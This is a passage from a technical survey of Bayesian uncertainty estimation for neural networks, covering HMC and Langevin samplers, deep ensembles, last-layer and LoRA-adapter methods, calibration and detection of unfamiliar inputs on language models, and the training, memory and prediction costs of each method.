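To test how good the real posterior is, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC with full gradients on modern networks, regardless of how much computation it took. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, it took the equivalent of 60 million passes through the training data, on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Most work on Bayesian networks at the time used at most a few thousand passes.

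To check that the samples covered the posterior, they ran separate chains and compared the variation between chains with the variation within each. The resulting statistic, R̂, is close to 1 when the chains have explored the same region. It was close to 1 for most weights and even closer for the network's outputs, which a detector uses.

On ordinary test data, the HMC average predicted better than standard training and deep ensembles at the ordinary temperature, T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues had needed much colder posteriors, a need that Izmailov and colleagues traced mostly to data augmentation. The scale of the prior also made little difference. These results weaken the argument against approximating the exact posterior.

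The HMC predictions then served as a reference for methods that need less computation. One measure of the difference was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. For example, predictions of (0.80, 0.20) and (0.70, 0.30) differ by 0.10. On CIFAR-10, SGLD was 0.110 away from HMC and deep ensembles were 0.115 away. Mean-field variational inference was further off. Deep ensembles therefore came about as close to HMC as SGLD, which is designed to sample the posterior, but neither reproduced the HMC predictions.

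The ranking reversed on corrupted test images, such as noisy or blurred copies of the originals. HMC was less accurate on these than deep ensembles and SGLD, and no better overall than a single ordinary network. Its closer approximation to the posterior was a disadvantage on the kind of shifted input that Bayesian averaging was supposed to handle.

In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq disputes that these were posterior samples, arguing that the sampler did not cover the posterior properly and that its averages generalized worse than ordinary training. They generalized worse only on the corrupted images. The doubt about coverage is harder to settle, because R̂ compares only the places that the chains visited and would still be close to 1 if every chain missed the same region.

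### Samplers that start from trained networks

Nobody will run 60 million passes for a car's camera. Recent samplers save time by starting from networks that ordinary training has already brought to a good solution. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, combined this with a sampler whose particle always moves at the same speed. If u is its direction and d is the number of weights, then over a short time dt

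dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) · ( ∇log p(w | D) / (d − 1) · dt + noise )

The factor I − uuᵀ removes the part of the gradient that points along u, so it can turn the particle but can't speed it up or slow it down. If the steps are small enough, the posterior remains the long-run distribution with any amount of noise, including none, whereas HMC needs fresh random momentum to sample correctly.

The full method trains several networks separately and starts one chain from each. Each chain takes 50,000 steps to tune itself and settle, then 10,000 more, from which it keeps every tenth or hundredth set of weights. The method skips HMC's accept-or-reject test and controls the energy error through the step size. Each chain needs 120,000 gradient computations, roughly a ninth as many as a standard self-tuning version of HMC used.

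The gains over the starting ensemble were clearest for small networks. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 95.6% to 97.0% with 7,452 weights, while accuracy on film reviews rose from 78.6% to 78.8% with 106,190 weights, the largest network Sommer and colleagues tried. They estimate that the whole procedure takes about twice as long as training the ensemble, but every step still uses all the training data.

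Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*. Since the dynamics tolerate any amount of noise, the researchers replaced the added noise with minibatch noise. This works in theory if the noise is equally strong in all directions, but real minibatch noise isn't. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian, their measure of bias was 0.003 with equal noise and 0.245 with unequal noise, which was worse than SGLD's 0.184.

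Rescaling each weight according to a running estimate of its gradient noise reduced the bias to 0.038. For larger networks, the sampler also tracks its usual energy errors and undoes any step whose error is above their 98th percentile. Without this safeguard, runs on a network of 428,000 weights diverged.

The resulting method runs on networks about 200 times larger than before. It reached 91.4% accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble. With an image transformer of 22 million weights, it reached 77.3%, compared with 76.9%. A version of SGLD that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size also reached 91.4% on CIFAR-10, so much of the improvement there may come from sampling around several solutions rather than from this particular sampler. The new method's more practical advantage seems to be that it is easier to tune. On a small language model, it improved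 on the ensemble at every initial step size over four orders of magnitude, while a minibatch version of HMC failed badly at some of them.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble drops the sampling stage altogether. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave this recipe:

1. Choose the number of networks, M. The recommended default is 5.
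2. Give each network its own random initial weights.
3. Train each one separately on the whole training set, in its own random order. The loss must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. The usual classification loss qualifies.
4. Optionally, also train on adversarial copies of the examples, altered by 1% of the input range in the direction that raises the loss.
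5. Average the M sets of output probabilities with equal weight.

An older way to make ensemble members differ is to train each one on a random resample of the data. A resample of the usual size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made the results worse. Random initial weights and random ordering of the training examples produced enough variety without it.

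"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" considers it more plausible to interpret dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights than as Bayesian inference, at least when the dropout rate isn't tuned on the training data. This led to the question of how well an ensemble without shared weights would do.

### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as a non-Bayesian alternative, and Rosso and colleagues still classify it that way in 2026. Others prefer to call it "frequentist". The basic objection to calling it Bayesian is that nothing ensures the members represent the posterior. Training moves each one towards a minimum of the loss, and the average weights them equally, however much posterior probability surrounds each minimum.

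The one-weight network makes the objection concrete. Its loss has a single minimum, so every member ends at w = 1.82 and the ensemble has no spread at all, whereas the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.30. With two weights and all the training data at (1, 1), the outcome depends on weight decay. The standard deviations of the output, for starting weights drawn from the standard Gaussian prior, are:

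| Input | Exact posterior | Ensemble with weight decay | Ensemble without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1), unfamiliar | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

As in the SWAG example, the data never change the difference between the two weights, so without weight decay each member keeps its initial difference. The random starts then provide exactly the uncertainty that the posterior assigns to the unfamiliar input. Weight decay removes this uncertainty, even though weight decay represents the prior in the Bayesian interpretation. Anchored ensembles, one of the variants that Gillis and Trappenberg list, avoid this by pulling each member's weights towards their own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero.

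Bayesian averaging and ensembles also differ in purpose. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and concentrates on the best one as data accumulate, while an ensemble keeps combining them all. Suppose a coin lands heads 40% of the time, and the only two candidate models give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.8. After many tosses, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on the 0.2 model, but the equal average of the two, 0.5, is closer to the truth. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expected ensembles to do better in cases like this, where no candidate is right.

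Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that separately trained networks can approximate the predictive distribution, which is what a Bayesian needs. In their view, the approximation requires a few weight settings that contribute different predictions, and these don't have to be faithful samples from the posterior.

Suppose a posterior has two equally probable peaks. On some unfamiliar input, networks near the first peak give class A a probability of about 0.9, and networks near the second give it about 0.1, so the correct average is about 0.5. Averaging a hundred samples from around the first peak still gives about 0.9, while averaging just two networks, one from each peak, gives about 0.5. If a random start is equally likely to lead to either peak, five networks trained from independent random starts will all end up at the same peak only about 6% of the time.

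The HMC study, which Izmailov also co-wrote, partly supports Wilson and Izmailov because deep ensembles came about as close to the reference predictions as SGLD did. That comparison used averaged predictions on familiar test images, so it doesn't establish that an ensemble's disagreement on unfamiliar images matches the posterior's. The toy networks show how far the two can differ.

### Why separate starts disagree more

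Stanislav Fort and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of why ensembles work well. A neural network's loss has many separate low regions. Weight settings within one region tend to compute nearly the same function. Training from a new random start usually leads to another region and a function that makes different mistakes. Laplace approximations, SWAG and mean-field variational inference each describe only one region, even when they model its shape carefully.

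With the two-peak posterior, sampling from both peaks instead of one could make a large difference to a detector. If two samples around the first peak give class A probabilities of 0.88 and 0.92, their mutual information is 0.002. If one network from each peak is used, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mutual information is 0.368.

Separate regions can still represent the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight setting but not the outputs. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Rosso and colleagues point out that low-loss paths connect these copies, which add redundancy rather than new hypotheses. Counting the peaks therefore greatly overstates the variety of functions available.

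The shared weights of Monte Carlo dropout seem to be a disadvantage here, and extra passes can't make up for them. If the members' errors have variance v and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

v · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M )

For illustration, a hundred dropout passes with a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the variance by only 10%, while five networks with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 64%. Rosso and colleagues found that dropout's mutual information fell as image transformers grew. They suggest that larger transformers learn smoother representations, so different masks give increasingly similar predictions.

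In *Efficient variational Bayesian neural network ensembles for outlier detection*, Pawlowski, Jaques and Glocker (2017) trained small networks on handwritten digits and tested whether disagreement between predictions would flag images of letters. Separately trained networks did best, and the researchers credited this to their different starting weights. But disagreement under dropout was in the same range as the ensemble's, roughly 0.1 to 1, so a lack of disagreement can't explain why dropout did worse.

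The dropout passes also disagreed about digits, the familiar inputs, whereas a detector needs members that disagree only about unfamiliar ones. With the main training schedule, five dropout passes classified only 71.4% of the digits correctly, compared with 86.3% for five separate networks. Dropout caught most of the letters but raised many more false alarms than the separate networks did.

The same experiment also fitted a Gaussian to the path of an SGLD run, an approach similar to SWAG. Samples from this Gaussian disagreed by only 0.001 to 0.01, and averaging ten samples instead of using one raised accuracy from 76.0% to 76.1%. The networks were small and trained for only 1,000 steps, so these figures don't show how modern networks would behave, but one would expect samples from a single narrow region to be nearly identical, as these were.

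### Cheaper ensembles

Several methods try to keep the variety of an ensemble without training and storing M full networks. BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives all members one shared weight matrix W per layer and lets each member m rescale it:

Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘ sₘᵀ)

BatchEnsemble's vectors rₘ and sₘ combine in the same form as Flipout's sign patterns, but training adjusts them and they stay fixed at prediction time. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds 2,000 parameters to the one million shared weights, so five members need 1.01 million parameters instead of 5 million. However, a member can only strengthen, weaken or flip the sign of whole rows and columns of the shared matrix, so it can't move to an unrelated solution on its own.

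Snapshot ensembles take all their networks from a single training run. The method lowers the learning rate so that the network settles, saves a copy, then raises the rate sharply so that the weights move away, and repeats the cycle. Each copy is a complete network, but it starts from where the previous one ended, and the weights may not move far enough to reach a different function. Pawlowski and colleagues reported that snapshot ensembles did not perform well on their digit task.

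MultiSWAG, from Wilson and Izmailov's 2020 paper, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks and samples from all of them. This takes more computation than fitting SWAG to one network, but the samples capture both the differences between regions of weight space and the variation within each region.

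## Treating only the last layer or an adapter as uncertain

BatchEnsemble's members share most of their weights but still differ in every layer, so each one needs its own forward pass. A more drastic shortcut keeps most of the weights fixed at their trained values and puts a distribution on only a small part of the network, usually the last layer or, in language models, an adapter (a small set of weights added for a particular task). This is how most Bayesian approximations are made to run on large models.

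### One pass through the body

Call everything before the last layer the body. It turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), the features, and the last layer multiplies them by a weight matrix W to get the logits:

z = W φ(x)

If only W is uncertain, φ(x) is the same for every sample, so it can be computed with one pass through the body. Each sample then takes a single matrix multiplication. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet needs about 4 billion multiplications per pass. Its last layer, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, accounts for about 2 million of them, so a hundred samples of that layer add about 5% to the computation of one ordinary pass.

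Last-layer dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani used in their digit-recognition network, applies its random masks to the features. With dropout rate p, the variance of logit k is

p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ Wₖⱼ² φⱼ(x)²

This depends on the sizes of the trained weights and the features, but not on whether any training example had similar features.

Last-layer Laplace fits the usual curvature-based Gaussian to the last-layer weights W alone. The logits are linear in W, so the linearized network is identical to the real one, and sampling W directly doesn't cause the underfitting seen in full networks. For a network with one logit, the logit's variance is φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x), where φ(x) is the input's feature vector and H is the curvature of the loss. Each training example adds curvature along its own feature vector, so the variance is small for combinations of features that were common in training and stays close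 to the prior variance for combinations that never occurred.

The two-weight example shows the difference if its inputs are now features. All ten training examples have features (1, 1), their labels average 2, and the dropout rate is 0.1. The standard deviations of the output are:

| Input | Features | Last-layer dropout | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
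| Unfamiliar, new features | (1, −1) | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Unfamiliar, familiar features | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Dropout can't distinguish any of the three inputs. Laplace recognizes the second but not the third.

### Variational last layers

James Harrison and colleagues introduced the variational Bayesian last layer in 2024. It learns its distribution during training, as Bayes by Backprop does, but needs no random draws to do so. In one version, each class k has a Gaussian over its row of W, with mean mₖ and covariance Sₖ. The average of exp(z) for a Gaussian z is exp(mean + half the variance), which gives an upper limit on the average loss for an example with label y. Leaving out a small noise term, it is

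−m_yᵀφ + log Σₖ exp( mₖᵀφ + ½ φᵀSₖφ )

The training objective adds the usual divergence from the prior to the loss. Suppose two classes have mean logits of 2 and 0, and the first is correct. The loss is 0.13 if the logits have no variance and 0.63 if each has a variance of 1. Training therefore shrinks the variance along features that occur in the training data. Along other features, only the divergence affects the variance, pulling it towards the prior's. The body can train at the same time, but its weights get no distribution.

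A second version puts a Gaussian for each class over the features themselves. An input's class probabilities then depend on how well its features fit each Gaussian, which widens if the class's centre is uncertain. An input far from every class can still get a high class probability, but its low density shows that it is unusual. For example, suppose there is a single feature and two classes centred at −1 and 1, both with variance 1. Between a feature value of 1 and a value of 6, which is far from both classes, the second class's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.99999, while its density falls by a factor of about 270,000.

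### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

All these last layers receive only the features φ(x). If an unfamiliar input has exactly the same features as a familiar one, every sampled W gives both inputs the same logits, W φ(x). Their mutual information is therefore also the same, and neither a better posterior nor more samples can distinguish them.

This can easily happen because a body trained to distinguish 19 kinds of street object need not encode bark, so it might give the tree stump nearly the same features as a patch of road. An unfamiliar input may also produce smaller features. If they are (0.5, 0.5) in the two-weight example, the Laplace standard deviation falls to 0.15, half its value for the training examples. Predictions from the sampled last layers then vary less for the unfamiliar input than for the familiar ones.

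Scores that measure distance between features have the same limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, includes the average distance from an input's last-layer features to those of its nearest training examples. This score needs no distribution over weights, but it is also small when the network's body gives an unfamiliar input features close to those of training examples.

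### Low-rank adapters

Even the last layer of a large language model is big. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments) and 4,096 features, so its last layer has roughly 525 million weights. Researchers have therefore treated the weights that change in fine-tuning as uncertain instead. Fine-tuning is the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task.

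A low-rank adapter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

h = W₀a + BAa

Here, a is the layer's input and h is its output. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the rank, often 8. At that rank, the adapter for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) give a total of roughly 6 million adapter parameters for Llama2-7B.

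Adapters usually sit in many layers, so a distribution over them also makes the features uncertain. Each sample then needs its own pass through the body of the network. The pretrained weights are still treated as known exactly, so the distribution covers only uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning.

**Dropout in the adapter** masks the input to A and leaves the path through W₀ unchanged. The masks may have little effect because each output of A sums over thousands of inputs. If 4,096 inputs contributed equally to a sum, a dropout rate of 0.1 would change that sum by about 0.5%. Real contributions are unequal and partly cancel, which makes the relative change larger.

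**Laplace-LoRA**, by Yang and colleagues, fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter. It treats A and B as separate layers and approximates the curvature of each with a Kronecker product of two factors. One factor is 8 × 8, but the other is 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the pretrained matrix, so the method stores a compressed version of it. It makes predictions with the linearized network and can use the estimated evidence to set the width of the prior.

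**BLoB** (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation) learns the distribution during fine-tuning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, gave each entry of A an independent Gaussian and left B without a distribution. A sampled weight matrix is

W = W₀ + B(M + Ω ∘ E)

where M holds the means, Ω the standard deviations and E fresh standard Gaussian noise. B starts at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model. Wang and colleagues argue that noise in B as well would make the outputs fluctuate so much early on that training would need an impractical number of samples. They also apply Flipout to A. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), BLoB trains 1.4 times as many parameters as a plain adapter.

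Because the noise passes through B, entries in the same column of W are correlated even though the entries of A are independent. But with rank 8, the noise can move a layer's 4,096 outputs in only eight directions, all fitted to the fine-tuning task. A also keeps the mean-field weakness, because each of its rows adds noise with variance Σⱼ Ωⱼ² aⱼ², which is the same for layer inputs of (1, 1) and (1, −1).

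Two later methods simplify BLoB further. ScalaBL, from the 2025 paper just cited, places a small diagonal matrix between B and A and makes only its r diagonal entries random. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) starts with a trained adapter and searches for the highest noise level that worsens its predictions only slightly.

### Language models trained without dropout

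Monte Carlo dropout needs no change to training if a network already uses dropout, but most large language models no longer do. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, published between 2018 and 2020, used a dropout rate of 0.1, but Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, report that large models now generally do without it. Pretraining typically passes over the data only once, which leaves little overfitting for dropout to prevent. (Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish such details.)

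Liu and colleagues also pretrained BERT-base and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and did better on follow-up tests of grammar and question answering. Adding dropout back to pretraining to get uncertainty estimates would therefore make the model worse.

One can switch dropout on after training, but the variational argument doesn't cover a network trained without it, and such a network hasn't learned to compensate for missing units. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025), dropping just 1% of the outputs of some higher layers reduced a language model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, from 70.1% to 67.5% with ten samples. Adding small random numbers to those outputs instead gave an accuracy of 70.8%.

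Earlier training with dropout doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 transformers with at most 355 million parameters to judge whether answers and story endings were correct. With a dropout rate of 0.1 and 100 passes, 10 of the 19 lost accuracy. DeBERTa-v3-base fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, and a RoBERTa model specialized in question answering fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing.

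These figures probably overstate the harm to Monte Carlo dropout. Caiado and Hahsler scored each pass separately and averaged the accuracies, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions before scoring, which can cancel some of the errors. Their test set also had only 200 examples. Even so, predictions from passes at chance level are a poor basis for an average.

Dropout in an adapter avoids the mismatch, because the adapter can be trained with dropout from the start even if the model was pretrained without it. The comparisons below mostly use adapter dropout.

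### Calibration on language models

Most experiments with Bayesian adapters measure calibration. They turn the language model into a classifier by comparing only the probabilities of the possible answers, such as the letters A to D.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, using ten samples for each sampling method. The table gives calibration errors for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and Winogrande, in which the model chooses the word that fills a gap in a sentence.

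| Method | ARC-Challenge, 1,119 training examples | Winogrande, 640 | Winogrande, 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.079 | 0.227 | 0.053 |
| Dropout in the adapter | 0.079 | 0.225 | 0.053 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.065 | 0.198 | 0.052 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.429 | 0.189 | 0.023 |
| BLoB | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.028 | 0.126 | 0.058 |

Ten dropout passes gave a calibration error within 0.002 of that from a single pass of an ordinary model. BLoB reduced the error substantially, but so did temperature scaling on the two small training sets. Temperature scaling is a non-Bayesian method that divides all the logits by one number fitted on validation data. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that it is probably the simpler choice for anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set. The differences between methods shrank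 as the training set grew.

Laplace-LoRA's calibration error of 0.429 on ARC-Challenge is strangely high. Its accuracy there was 88%, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.12 of the error, and the model must have been far too unsure of correct answers. Wang and colleagues also found poor calibration on the easier half of the same question set, where Laplace-LoRA's error on Llama2-7B was 33%, compared with 12% for dropout and 4% for BLoB. But Yang and colleagues, who developed the method, reported 5% for the same model and questions. Laplace-LoRA's calibration seems to depend heavily on details of the setup.

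Yang and colleagues also compared a distribution over all the adapters with one over only the output layer's adapter. On the small Winogrande set, the calibration error of Llama2-7B was 31% with ordinary fine-tuning, 29% with ten dropout passes, 23% with Laplace on the output layer and 2% with Laplace on all adapters. Much of the gap between the two Laplace versions came from the choice of prior, so these results are not decisive against last-layer methods. When they chose the prior on validation data instead of by the model evidence, the error was 12% for the output layer and 8% for all adapters, and on the medium-sized Winogrande set the output layer alone did slightly better (4% against 5%).

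Calibration can also fail on questions from a different source than the training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on college physics. The calibration error was 30% for both ordinary fine-tuning and dropout, and 18% for both BLoB and an ensemble of three adapters. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest error, at 14%, but was still badly overconfident.

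### Detecting unfamiliar questions

Better calibration does not show that a method can detect unfamiliar inputs. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the logits by a constant. With two classes, this changes the probabilities but not how the inputs rank by confidence, so calibration can improve greatly while the AUROC stays the same.

A poorly calibrated method can still rank examples well, and dropout may be one. Samplawski and colleagues used mutual information to choose which examples a model should learn from next, a task that depends only on how the score ranks them. Dropout performed about as well as BLoB, despite much worse calibration. They also added heavy noise to radiology images and measured how unsure an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model was when it answered wrongly. The model was much less confident with BLoB or Laplace-LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, though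 temperature scaling was again competitive. Lower confidence on noisy images is desirable, but this measurement doesn't show how well the score separates noisy images from clean ones.

Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, tested detection directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either RACE, a reading comprehension test, or OpenBookQA. As unfamiliar inputs, they used mathematics, computer science and health questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, with familiar questions as the positive class. Chance level is the share of familiar questions in the test set rather than 0.5, so the scores aren't comparable with AUROCs.

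| Method | RACE, top probability | RACE, mutual information | OpenBookQA, top probability | OpenBookQA, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.960 | – | 0.898 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.890 | 0.824 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.943 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.837 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.252 | 0.272 | 0.247 | 0.246 |
| Evidential Transformation Network | 0.968 | 0.945 | 0.917 | 0.898 |

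Dropout beat the ensemble in three of the four columns, a better result than expected from its calibration. But it hardly improved on the ordinary model. When both used the top probability, dropout scored 0.006 higher on RACE and 0.008 lower on OpenBookQA. Mutual information, the score designed for unfamiliar inputs, did clearly worse on OpenBookQA than the ordinary model's top probability.

Chun and colleagues' method scored highest for each training set. It feeds the language model's last-layer features to a small extra network, which computes how strongly to scale each input's logits. The scaled logits define a distribution over class probabilities, so the language model runs only once.

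Laplace-LoRA's scores look more like the result of a failed run than a fair measurement. Chun and colleagues also tested how well each method's confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones on familiar questions, from RACE. Even there, Laplace-LoRA scored 0.65, worse than the roughly 0.89 that a random ranking would have scored, given that 89% of the model's answers were correct.

The unfamiliar questions in this test may also be harder. Wang and colleagues' Llama2-7B models answered about 82% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, but only 29% to 32% of the college physics questions in MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that is less confident on hard questions would separate the two sets well even if it could not detect that they came from different sources. Questions that are absent from the fine-tuning data may also not be unfamiliar to the model, because they may cover material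 that appeared many times in its pretraining data.

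## What each method costs in training, memory and prediction

Houben and colleagues counted scalability among the strengths of Monte Carlo dropout, but scalability covers several different requirements. A method may need extra training, memory, or time for every prediction. It may also require new code or a different architecture, and it may not work with an already trained network.

The table compares the methods' training, memory and prediction requirements for a network with 25 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-50. The figures are based on 20 samples per prediction, except for the deep ensemble, which has ten members.

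| Method | Extra training | Memory | Passes per prediction | Changes to code | Can use a trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | 100 MB | 20 | Leave dropout on | Yes, if it trained with dropout |
| Bayes by Backprop | Own run, up to twice the computation per step | 200 MB | 20 | New layers | Only as a starting point |
| IVON | Own run, at about the usual cost | 200 MB | 20 | New optimizer | Only as a starting point |
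| Laplace, Kronecker | Curvature measurement | About 700 MB | 1, plus a backward pass per output | Add-on after training | Yes |
| Laplace, last layer | Curvature measurement | About 120 MB | 1 | Add-on after training | Yes |
| SWAG, rank 20 | Some further training | 2.2 GB | 20 | Recording of weights, batch normalization updates | Yes, with further training |
| Posterior sampling | One long run, or far more | 2 GB | 20 | Sampler instead of optimizer | Only as a starting point |
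| Deep ensemble | Nine more full runs | 1 GB | 10 | Almost none | As one member |

### Memory

At 4 bytes each, 25 million weights take 100 MB. Monte Carlo dropout stores nothing else, because the software generates the masks as it needs them. Bayes by Backprop and IVON store a mean and a spread for every weight, which takes 200 MB. Ten ensemble members take 1 GB. SWAG with a rank-20 covariance stores 22 numbers for each weight (an average, a variance and 20 recorded deviations), which takes 2.2 GB.

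A car can't update the batch normalization statistics of new SWAG samples for every camera frame, so its developers would have to draw the 20 samples in advance and store them as complete networks, which takes 2 GB.

The Kronecker form of Laplace can need several times as much memory as the network itself. In a square fully connected layer, the factors are twice the size of the weights. The ratio is higher in a 3 × 3 convolution, because each output depends on nine positions in every input channel. Such a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 2.4 million weights, but its factors contain 21.5 million numbers. The factors for all layers of a ResNet-50 contain about 154 million numbers, which take up 615 MB on top of the network's own 100 MB.

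Zhang and colleagues found an even larger gap when they applied Laplace to an object detector for cars. The detector took up 35 MB and its Kronecker factors 651 MB. Restricting the approximation to the output layers that produce the boxes reduced the factors to 173 MB. The factors for a ResNet-50's single output layer add only 21 MB.

Training needs additional memory because the Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each value it adjusts. Ordinary training of the example network therefore takes 300 MB, not counting gradients and other temporary data. Bayes by Backprop adjusts two values per weight, so it needs 600 MB with Adam. IVON needs only 300 MB because it calculates the spreads from one of its running averages.

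Posterior sampling uses the most memory if many samples are kept. In *Scaling Up Bayesian Neural Networks with Neural Networks*, Moslemi, Meng and colleagues (2023) kept 2,000 samples from each of their baseline samplers. Their largest network had 171,313 weights, so 2,000 samples took up 1.4 GB. The same number of samples from the example network would take up 200 GB.

A full ensemble of large language models takes too much memory, but an ensemble of adapters takes little. At 2 bytes per weight, ten copies of a model with 7 billion weights take 140 GB, while ten adapters with 6 million weights each take 120 MB.

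### Training

Monte Carlo dropout is hard to beat on training, since any network that already uses dropout needs no extra work. Deep ensembles are at the other extreme. Hofman and colleagues report these approximate training times on a single data-centre GPU:

| Dataset | Single network | Ensemble-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 hours | 5 hours |
| ImageNet | 3 hours | 25 hours |

The CIFAR-10 ratio is expected for ten members trained from scratch. The ImageNet training times are shorter than usual because all the networks started from published ImageNet weights and trained for only 20 more passes through the data. The ensemble members shared their starting weights and differed only through the randomness of training, so they were probably more alike than members with separate random starts.

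*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports a smaller gap in training time for networks that predict how a bumper beam deforms in a crash. One Concrete Dropout network trained in about 2.6 hours, while a ten-member ensemble took about 10 hours on a much faster GPU. Ten runs at the dropout network's pace would have taken about 26 hours.

Training with Bayes by Backprop is riskier than training an ensemble, which is predictable because each member is an ordinary network. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) replaced the layers of published image classifiers with Bayes by Backprop layers that use Flipout. On traffic signs, some runs never reached useful accuracy. Accuracy often stayed flat for a long initial phase, sometimes for all 200 passes through the data, and raising the learning rate to shorten this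 phase caused numerical errors. Training succeeded on CIFAR-10, but accuracy was 69%, compared with 82% for the original network.

Making only a few layers probabilistic reliably solved the training problem. Weiss and Tonella recommend starting with just the last layer and warn against copying an ordinary architecture and swapping in Flipout layers. A developer who followed the simplest recipe for Bayes by Backprop would therefore need more compute than a single run takes, because finding settings that work would require additional runs.

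Moslemi and colleagues tried to make posterior sampling faster. They collected 200 samples in the usual way, trained a second network to predict the original network's outputs from its weights, and used the second network for the remaining steps. On simulated data with 5 million examples, this produced effectively independent samples 16 times as fast as their baseline sampler, and it was three times as fast as a deep ensemble with similarly reliable uncertainty intervals. However, the original network had only 52,832 weights. The second network takes all of them as inputs, so a larger original network needs a larger second network.

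### Starting from an existing network

In *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library for uncertainty estimation, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) classify both Monte Carlo dropout and Laplace as post-hoc methods, which lightly modify a network that is already trained. This allowed Weiss and Tonella to test Monte Carlo dropout on eight pretrained ImageNet networks, which already contained dropout layers. They could not test ensembles or Flipout on these networks.

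Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition of "post-hoc" that excludes Monte Carlo dropout, because its averaged prediction generally differs from the original network's output. Engineers who switched an approved detector to averaged predictions would have to test it again. Linearized Laplace avoids this retesting.

Laplace also works on networks trained without dropout, such as most large language models. It needs training data to measure the curvature, but perhaps not much. When Zhang and colleagues used only 5% or 10% of the training set, two of their three quality measures hardly changed, but the third fell noticeably.

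Other methods can start from a trained network and train it further. *Uncertainty in Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on Embedded Systems* (2023) describes adding SWAG to pretrained segmentation networks by continuing their training and recording the weights every 50 steps. It uses only the diagonal of the covariance, which would reduce SWAG's memory in the 25-million-weight example from 2.2 GB to 200 MB. To train a mean-field network on ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues centred both the prior and the initial Gaussians on pretrained weights.

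### Prediction time

Monte Carlo dropout's low training cost comes with slow predictions. *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020) gives the prediction time as

S · F + c

where S is the number of samples, F is the time for one forward pass and c is the time needed to compute the uncertainty from the outputs. In computer vision, F is usually much larger than c, so 20 samples take about 20 times as long as one ordinary prediction.

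Houben and colleagues estimated that full Monte Carlo dropout makes prediction take 20 to 100 times as much computation, which matches the number of passes people commonly use. For last-layer dropout, they estimated 2 to 10 times as much.

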